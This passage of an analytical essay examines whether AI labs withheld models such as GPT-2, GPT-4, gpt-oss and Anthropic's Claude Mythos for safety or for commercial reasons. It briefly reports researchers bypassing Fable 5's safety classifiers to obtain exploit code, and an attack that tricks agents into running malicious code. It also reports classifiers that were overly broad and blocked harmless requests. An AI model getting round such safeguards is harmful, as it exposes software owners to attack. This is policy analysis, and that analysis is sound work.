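On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish the model after all. OpenAI had helped him test it, and his *Addendum* (2019) gives the results. On LAMBADA, the long-passage test, his model had a perplexity of 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better). His model did worse even than the record GPT-2 had broken. He admitted to beginner's mistakes in measuring its quality, such as letting training and test material mix, and doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2.

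Leahy still withheld his model. He thought he had found its faults and could easily fix them, and that someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. He also felt that publishing it would undermine his "overall message", which he thought did not depend on how good this model was. OpenAI's critics would have found it absurd for a company to withhold a model it knew to be weak, but Leahy did so with no product to sell, so it is hard to see a commercial motive.

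His failure also shows that OpenAI's secrecy had some effect. Leahy had the published paper, enough chips and a model of the right size, but he had to guess at training settings that OpenAI had left out. He blamed the difference in results on his own choices.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. In late August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, they published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests. They too had no experience of language modelling, and they used computing power donated by Google. They valued the computing power at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would cost less. Jeremy Howard's February estimate had started from the same sum.

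The students built a large model of their own by adapting the code for Grover, even though Grover's makers had held back their largest models. Like OpenAI, the students collected training data from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. They tried several times to contact GPT-2's researchers about details of the model and its testing, but could not reach them.

Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that OpenAI was wrong to assume GPT-2 was hard to rebuild. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy could work only if that were true, and that two novices had rebuilt the model. They added that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them too.

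OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say when they had finished, and it said such conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these copies were closer to the Brown students' model or to Leahy's. Meanwhile, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2 itself.

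### How much time did withholding buy?

People who could only download a finished model waited just under three months for the medium version and about six for the 774-million-parameter version. They could get a full-size model from the Brown students after a little more than six months, or from OpenAI after almost nine. An organisation with $50,000 and some skilled staff could have built its own sooner, but without dates for the private copies, nobody can say how long that would have taken.

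Zachary Lipton may have been right that many laboratories could match GPT-2 within a month or two, but the critics underestimated how many others would follow OpenAI in withholding their models. Six months passed before anyone published a full-size copy, largely because organisations that could have done so chose not to. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and Grover's developers had explicitly followed its example.

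As Howard had predicted, copying GPT-2 cost too little to stop a foreign government. The delay would have done more to stop spammers and pranksters, but any such delay becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced in January 2026 that he could train a model as capable as GPT-2 in three hours for about $73.

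AI researchers did use the delay to discuss what they should publish. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, held a dinner on the subject in March and later started a project on publication norms with OpenAI. OpenAI also testified to Congress in June about machine-made media. None of this proves that the delay justified making researchers wait for the model, but it did serve one of the purposes OpenAI had given for it.

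### Was there no danger, or did the delay prevent harm?

The lack of known harm has two obvious explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as the critics said. Or it may have been dangerous enough to justify caution, and the delay and its small number of users kept the harm low.

The delay could explain why little misuse of GPT-2 was seen in the spring and summer of 2019, but OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. The delay could have prevented harm after that only if people had used the time to build defences. The main technical defence was detection, and by OpenAI's own figures it was not ready. If many people had been waiting to abuse GPT-2, little would have stopped them after the release.

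By November the medium version of GPT-2 had been public for six months and the 774-million-parameter version for eleven weeks, and OpenAI had seen no misuse of either. Readers found the 774-million version's text nearly as credible as the full model's. Publishing everything in February would therefore probably have caused no visible disaster. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release at OpenAI, has said much the same, but maintains that taking the chance would have been irresponsible given what the company knew then.

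The absence of visible harm is strong evidence against a large public catastrophe caused by GPT-2, but only weak evidence against small abuses. A few thousand fake product reviews or a modest spam campaign could have passed unnoticed in 2019. They would be hard to find now, since a detector that errs on one post in twenty would flag far more genuine posts than fake ones. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the calm was due to lack of interest. GPT-2 was hard to steer and its longer texts tended to become incoherent, so a paid human writer may have been the better choice. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering outside developers access to newer models through its API, which gave people who wanted better machine-written text an alternative.

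How people used those newer models does not settle the question either. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that misuse through its API often came "in different forms than we feared most". The cyberattacks it later reported to the American government were not among the four dangers it had listed for GPT-2, although phishing, one of those four, is a common way to begin an attack. Abuse of a stronger model supports the general worry about text generators that OpenAI described to The Next Web in 2019, but it does not show that GPT-2 could have been used to do the same damage.

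Clark came to see it as a problem of timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him looking back on the decision in 2024, when he was at Anthropic. He compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but have little chance of predicting when. He thought this was "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy, and he advised caution about giving governments new powers over AI because governments rarely give powers back. This was a considerable concession from someone who had defended the GPT-2 decision on Twitter, but Willison notes that Clark stood by the original recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

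### OpenAI changes its account

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to the need to practise for that leap on weaker systems. It said it had come to expect gradual progress, and so preferred "iterative deployment", in which it releases each system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next.

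The original wording was harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that called the caution "disproportionate" to GPT-2's apparent power. That version also said that OpenAI "didn't release the model", which could have led readers to conclude that OpenAI never published GPT-2. The later text corrects this to "initially didn't release".

Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that "none of" the caution over GPT-2 had rested on a belief in sudden leaps, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one was already iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He feared the company was preparing to dismiss future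 concerns as alarmist unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 record mostly supports him. OpenAI's February announcement named ordinary misuses such as spam and fake news, none of which requires AGI. Still, his account fits the months after May better than the original decision, because in February OpenAI had not yet committed to releasing the larger versions.

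Altman's remark about "misplaced worry" comes from the adaptability section of a statement of OpenAI's principles dated 26 April 2026, where he argues that the company must be free to change its positions as it learns. He wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about publishing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society. In hindsight, he said, the worry was obviously misplaced, but it had led the company to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things it had worked out. Altman thus traced OpenAI's current approach to GPT-2, which the company had presented in 2025 as the opposite of that approach.

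Altman offered no new evidence about GPT-2, and he had reasons to tell the story this way. The Decoder read the principles as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions and probably also as an indirect reply to criticism of its deal with the Pentagon. A company that sells its models to as many people as possible benefits if people believe it once worried too much about releasing them. Altman did not extend his verdict to later systems. In the same statement, he warned that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and said that OpenAI may have to give people less freedom in exchange for more safety.

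Altman largely agrees with the critics of 2019 about how dangerous GPT-2 was. He does not agree that the warning was a stunt, since he still describes OpenAI as having been nervous, and a mistaken forecast does not by itself prove that the company was insincere.

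## Has safety been used as a cover for commercial secrecy?

OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, but it withheld the weights of the language models that followed. When Sam Altman announced in March 2025 that the company would again release a model's weights, Fortune (2025) called it OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology company. Critics who make the secrecy charge think OpenAI had been using safety as a pretext to protect this value all along.

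People who accuse AI companies of using safety as a cover for commercial secrecy have more evidence to draw on than those who say models are withheld for publicity. OpenAI gave reasons for not publishing its models, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk has since put thousands of pages of internal messages and testimony on the public record.

### Why OpenAI sold GPT-3 instead of publishing it

In June 2020 OpenAI made GPT-3 the basis of its first commercial product, an API. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out the contrast with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI later told the American government that GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark.

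In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the API, but once a model is published, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

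OpenAI gave money as its first reason for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights, so GPT-3 is a poor example of a company hiding a commercial motive behind safety. Its second reason, that GPT-3 was expensive to run, is also partly commercial. The expense was a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have published the weights as well. Other companies could then have run GPT-3 on their own servers and sold access to small businesses, perhaps for less than OpenAI charged.

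The safety reason had some substance. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It also let a few academics study possible misuse, including researchers at the Middlebury Institute who had made extremist propaganda with GPT-2.

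In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while continuing to offer the API (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. Fear of misuse can explain why OpenAI would share GPT-3 only with a company able to guard it, but it explains the exclusivity less well. Every extra copy adds some risk of theft, but an exclusive licence rules out a second licensee however careful it is. Exclusivity is also worth paying for because competitors can't get the same licence.

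OpenAI needed the money. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that OpenAI's plans required giant data centres full of very expensive computers, according to the Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* As late as March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement saying that OpenAI could build the most value by developing new technology and "not commercial products", though it left room for licensing. Musk's lawyers claim that Microsoft then halved its planned first investment to $1 billion, hoping to push OpenAI to commercialise. This is one side's account of the other's motives, but an API was an obvious way for OpenAI to earn money without handing over its model.

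### Why both motives lead to the same decision

An API keeps a model's weights from both criminals and competitors, and a company can use the same customer records to send bills and to catch abuse. The decision to offer an API is therefore very weak evidence of whether a company is motivated by safety or commercial interest.

The two motives are even harder to separate if the company fears a race. If its managers believe that less careful competitors would build dangerous systems sooner if they knew its methods, they have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep those methods secret from the same companies.

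Criminals can use a model's weights to write phishing emails, but they can't do that with its parameter count or a description of its training data. Those details are useful mainly to people who could train a large model of their own. If a company cites safety as its reason for withholding them, its concern must be what other developers will build.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its design and the mixture of texts it was trained on. The company's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

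Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to The Verge the day after GPT-4 launched. He said the model had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make and that many companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected this to change as models became capable of greater harm. He regarded training data as technology too, and said OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the parameter count. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said the company had been "wrong" to be so open.

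Sutskever's answer is the best evidence that OpenAI kept GPT-4's workings secret mainly for commercial reasons. It also weakens the accusation that safety was a cover, since he volunteered the commercial reason and said that it mattered more. Brian Merchant complained that OpenAI treated GPT-4's workings as too dangerous to reveal, but the company had not made so strong a claim about safety. A milder criticism still holds, which is that mentioning safety alongside competition may make an ordinary trade secret sound more public-spirited than it is.

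Sutskever may also have left out a legal motive. Commentators suggested at the time that OpenAI feared lawsuits over copyrighted material in its training data. Neither of the two reasons in the technical report covers that fear, and a company that had it would gain little by announcing it.

### What outside auditors can see

One way to tell whether a company is withholding details for safety or for commercial secrecy is to look at what it tells auditors who have agreed to keep its secrets. Telling them how a model was built does not give that information to criminals, and independent auditors have no competing product to improve. If the company withholds the architecture even from them, it can hardly be doing so to prevent misuse. But auditors can leak information, and some later work for competitors, so a refusal would suggest commercial secrecy without proving it.

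In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to show more technical details to additional outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was the right kind of promise, but OpenAI did not name the parties or set a date.

OpenAI did let outsiders test how GPT-4 behaved, including the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit whose researchers ran the TaskRabbit test. According to the system card, the centre could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version. This made its tests less informative about what a thief could do with the model, because a thief with the weights could train it further. OpenAI could have let the centre fine-tune GPT-4 on OpenAI's servers without handing over the weights. It may not have done so because it was short of time before the launch or reluctant to reveal too much.

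### The 2016 email about becoming less open

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued the company, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. OpenAI (2024) replied the following week by publishing some of his old emails, one of which has become the most quoted document in the argument about its secrecy.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, shows that the exchange began on 2 January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk about his interviews praising open-source AI. The writer warned that this approach might increase the danger to the world and linked to a blog essay called "Should AI be open?". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

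Sutskever answered within an hour that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow very suddenly. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. As OpenAI came closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

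In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. VentureBeat included those words in its report on the emails, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from them that OpenAI's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". On this reading, OpenAI shared its research while it needed to attract scientists and stopped once it had hired them and had a product to sell.

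Those who take OpenAI's safety reasons seriously can point out that Sutskever was writing privately to his co-founders, in answer to a question about danger, less than a month after they had announced a nonprofit with no product. OpenAI did not invent the safety argument for secrecy to protect GPT-3, whatever its motives in 2020 or 2023.

The email also fits the secrecy charge less well than its reputation suggests. Sutskever gave a self-interested reason for being open and a safety reason for becoming closed, whereas the charge requires a self-interested reason for becoming closed. The email does more to undermine OpenAI's early promises of openness. In December 2015 Altman had drafted an announcement about "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible". The founders were all thinking about recruitment, including Musk, who told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract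 top talent".

Other early messages support the safety explanation. In an October 2015 email, which The Verge described from the trial exhibits, Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for any dangerous release. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the directors' consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling a fact checker at Wired that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The founders were therefore ready to tell the press about this exception to sharing, although their talk of openness made it easy to miss.

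By 2018 OpenAI's founders were also discussing a competitive reason for secrecy. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not seriously compete with Google. He added that continuing to do research in the open might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was "exactly right", though he was mainly endorsing the proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

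Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which said that "safety and security concerns" would reduce what the company published and did not mention competition as a reason. Among the early emails, this sequence best supports the secrecy charge, because at least two of OpenAI's leaders had recently received a competitive argument for secrecy, and the company then gave the public only the safety argument. But nothing in the messages connects Karpathy's advice to the wording of the charter, and Sutskever had made the safety argument two years earlier. The founders also thought it would be dangerous for Google to build powerful AI first, so they saw even a wish not to help Google as partly about safety.

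On the day of Karpathy's email, Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI must be seen to benefit other researchers and encourage openness by example. In the same list he asked for more work on safety, in place of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions, and said it would not matter who won if everyone died. People who distrust OpenAI and people who trust it can both find support in these remarks.

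### Publishing a model to hurt a competitor

OpenAI's leaders discussed competition most openly when they were thinking about releasing a model. In July 2022 the international research collaboration BigScience published the weights of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model slightly larger than GPT-3. Stability AI, a young company that had just released a popular image generator, was also giving its models away.

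On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to build a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted from the court record in Willison, 2026). He thought such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money.

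*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces text messages from the same year. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, a senior executive who was chief technology officer by the time GPT-4 launched, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she said that rushing out a model within weeks because Stability was about to publish a similar one was "not in line at all with my motivations".

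These messages show that companies can also use openness to hurt competitors. A rich company can give away a model it no longer depends on and leave start-ups with nothing to sell. A company's decision to publish or withhold weights therefore doesn't prove whether its motive is generosity or greed.

If Altman was willing to let anyone download a model about as strong as GPT-3, as his email suggests, he can no longer have thought that the risk of misuse was a decisive reason to keep GPT-3's weights private. This doesn't show that he was insincere in 2020, when OpenAI knew much less about how people would use such models. The part of the email that Willison quotes does not discuss safety, but Altman refers to "extensive discussions", which may have covered it. OpenAI did not release the model, and it launched ChatGPT two months after the email.

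### What the trial left undecided

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports that Musk testified he had wanted "an open-source nonprofit", the opposite of Google. His replies to the 2016 email and the draft charter ("Sounds fine") count against the idea that OpenAI had promised him it would publish everything. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or used safety as an excuse for secrecy.

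The evidence is also one-sided in places, because lawyers chose much of it. Musk owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and the judge called it ironic that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described. OpenAI accuses him of quoting selectively, and it published a post comparing a line his lawyers had taken from Brockman's diary with a longer extract. OpenAI had also been selective when it cut the words about recruitment.

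Some testimony concerned models that OpenAI released without the expected checks. In a deposition quoted by Heath, former director Tasha McCauley agreed that Altman was dismissed in November 2023 partly because he had not disclosed that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without review by the joint safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip internal safety review.

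This testimony is a reason to doubt that safety governed OpenAI's decisions. It does not directly support the secrecy charge, because a company that skips a review to release a model isn't using safety to hide one. At most, it makes the company less credible when it cites safety as a reason for withholding something else.

### An open model delayed for safety tests

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that could compete with OpenAI's. Soon afterwards Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" over open source, according to Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only*. At the end of March he promised an open model within months. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying his researchers had found something unexpected and needed more time.

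On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the release again. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. On 5 August, the company published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

OpenAI also published a study of the worst harm others might do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classes as "High" and that it added little to the danger from open models already available. Outside experts had reviewed the method.

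The stated reason for the delay fits what OpenAI did. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and OpenAI tested the kind of tampering that published weights allow, then went ahead when the results were reassuring. But the study does not prove that testing caused the delay. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the postponement, and OpenAI may have welcomed the extra weeks to improve its own. An internal schedule showing which work was unfinished on 11 July would be better evidence than either side's account.

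In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and described its architecture, but it did not publish the training data or enough detail for others to repeat the training. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model needed only the weights. If OpenAI thought the weights were safe to release, fear of misuse is a poor explanation for withholding the data. Competition or fear of copyright claims is a better one. OpenAI may also have worried that other developers would apply the same methods to stronger models.

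### Two voice models held back over impersonation

Voice models are a useful comparison because paying customers can use them to impersonate people even when the models run on the developer's own servers. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. The company said it would not release the model or the code because of the risk of misuse. But it published a research paper on how Voicebox worked, along with details of a classifier that could tell its output from real speech.

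Meta withheld the Voicebox model, which an impersonator could have used at once, and published the paper, which was more useful to other researchers, including those at competing companies. This is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss two years later. Voicebox is hard to see as a case of commercial secrecy, especially since Meta gave away the weights of its language model Llama 2 the following month. The paper would still have helped a skilled team build a copy, so withholding the model mainly stopped people who could not build one themselves.

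In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was already using it to make the standard voices in ChatGPT and its API. The company let a small group of partners imitate other voices if they had the speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. It mentioned the danger of misuse in an election year and did not say whether or when it would offer the service more widely. A year later, the service was still not more widely available.

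OpenAI was more secretive than Meta, revealing little about how Voice Engine worked. But secrecy doesn't explain why the company refused to sell voice imitation through its API the way it sold access to GPT-3 and GPT-4. Customers would have received only sound, and the weights would have stayed on OpenAI's servers. The restriction cost the company sales while ElevenLabs, a start-up, was already selling voice cloning to the public.

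OpenAI may have restricted its software out of concern for people who might be impersonated, fear of being blamed if somebody used it to fake a candidate's voice, or both.

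## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld, and who called it marketing?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said in the same post that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Some details had already leaked at the end of March because the company misconfigured the software behind its website, as mtslive recounts in *The Day After Mythos*. Anthropic therefore chose how to present the model in April, but not when the public first heard of it.

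### Project Glasswing

Nearly all software contains flaws, and many go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and feared that some would be less careful with them. It wanted the owners of important software to find and repair their flaws first.

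Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them and the launch partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

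Journalists and critics soon attributed to Anthropic the view that Mythos Preview was "too dangerous to release", as they had with OpenAI and GPT-2. The announcement did not use those words, but the paraphrase is fairer this time. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and that it would test new safeguards on a weaker model that posed less risk. It also wrote that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

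Parts of the post also served as advertising. Anthropic included praise from partners and reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of programming tests. It also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a position that suits its interests as an American AI company. But the test scores were also part of the evidence for the warning, since Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its programming skill.

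### Release with safeguards in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company said it was working as fast as it could towards a general release, which would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other AI developers "have yet to develop".

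A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying in its launch post that the new safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards against hacking removed. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for both versions, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

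The posts of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile completely. Anthropic and outside testers had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the company must have known on 2 June that a release was possible soon. In its defence, Anthropic had called in the earlier post for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones it launched were not precise, since they blocked most questions about biology and chemistry and many harmless ones about security. Anthropic said it had accepted "overly broad safeguards" so that it could release the model sooner. Even so, the 2 June post would have led most readers to expect a longer wait.

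### Why Fable 5 was suspended

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could circumvent the guardrails.

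Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It added that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new models from coming out. Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could write the same demonstration.

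On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

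Anthropic suspended Fable 5 to comply with an order it opposed, so the suspension is not another example of a company choosing to withhold its own model. Anthropic did argue, as its critics had in April, that cheaper models could find the same flaws. It was not contradicting itself, because it was referring to a handful of simple flaws in one report and maintained that Mythos 5 could do much more. But people who believe it exaggerated the danger in April will notice that it played down a danger when alarm threatened its sales.

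### The accusers

Sam Altman made the best-known accusation that month on the podcast Core Memory, in a remark reported by Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* and other outlets. He called the combination of a frightening warning and a short list of customers "clearly incredible marketing", and compared it to someone announcing that they have built a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). He conceded that some safety concerns are real, but suggested that people in the industry use them to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

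Altman's joke gets the $100 million backwards, since Anthropic's announcement offered that sum to its partners as credit. Partners would have to pay once they had used it up, so Anthropic was still selling protection, but not for $100 million. Altman also had an interest in criticising Anthropic, because OpenAI competes with it for the same customers and investors. In the same interview, he said OpenAI would favour broader releases, though it later restricted access to its own models' strongest hacking abilities. He knows the business well, but his reported remarks contain no inside information about Anthropic's motives.

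After the June release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, accused Anthropic in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of playing the media "like a fiddle". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that it released the model two months later, just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before they helped found Anthropic. He argued that they had been following the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

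The overlap in staff is real, but it cannot settle the matter, because people who sincerely believe in withholding dangerous models would also do it twice. The release that followed the warning is not suspicious in itself either, since every staged release ends that way and Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to reach a release. Marcus has a better point about speed. He writes that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on", and on 2 June the company itself had mentioned safeguards that nobody had yet developed, so it is reasonable to ask how much had changed in a week. Marcus also had a stake in the answer, because he had told his readers in April not to panic.

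Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Mythos was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", and that the limited release prevented independent experts from checking Anthropic's claims. She told NBC News that the company's technical post left out many details needed for verification. The Observer reported her complaint that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. This rate matters because too many false alarms can waste more of users' time than the tool saves.

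Khlaaf's institute works as a critic of the AI industry, and in July it published an attack that tricks AI agents into running malicious code while they scan software for security holes. It has a reputation to maintain and a professional reason to doubt that AI will make software safer, but it has no rival model to sell. Whatever readers think of the institute, they can check whether Anthropic published a false-positive rate. We can't infer from the omission why Anthropic withheld the model, because a company with a sincere fear can still publish a poor justification for it.

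The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought the alarm was overdone, saying in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026) that many smaller models were just as capable. The writer Cal Newport saw steady progress rather than a leap, but added in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that it was hard to be sure while Anthropic kept the model private. Both mainly disputed the claim that the model was dangerous, which outsiders have since been able to test.

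In its posts about Glasswing and Fable 5, Anthropic defends the delay on its merits and does not mention the accusation of marketing. When it released Fable 5, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could", which is at least consistent with what it wrote in April.

### Publicity before a share offering

Anthropic was raising a great deal of money while warning about Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed to go public, in a close race with OpenAI. ScheerPost (2026) argued that month that an AI company needs a story about world-changing power, because promising to make life slightly easier won't get it valued at a trillion dollars. A product that threatens the world's software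 fits that story.

Anthropic gave a dramatic warning shortly before it raised money, and a general release followed in time for the sales to appear in its accounts. One would expect this timing if Anthropic was courting investors. But companies like Anthropic and OpenAI raise money so often that almost any big announcement will come shortly before a funding round. Investors also had Anthropic's sales and other products to consider, so nobody can tell from the valuation how much the warning contributed.

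Withholding the model also had disadvantages for a company about to sell shares. For two months, Anthropic could not sell its best model to most of its customers. Calling a product a matter of national security also invites government attention, and Bove notes that the possibility of officials switching off Anthropic's models could itself hinder the offering. Anthropic may not have foreseen this risk in April. A message from the spring in which its executives discussed the warning's effect on investors would be much better evidence than the dates.

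### Premium sales to large companies

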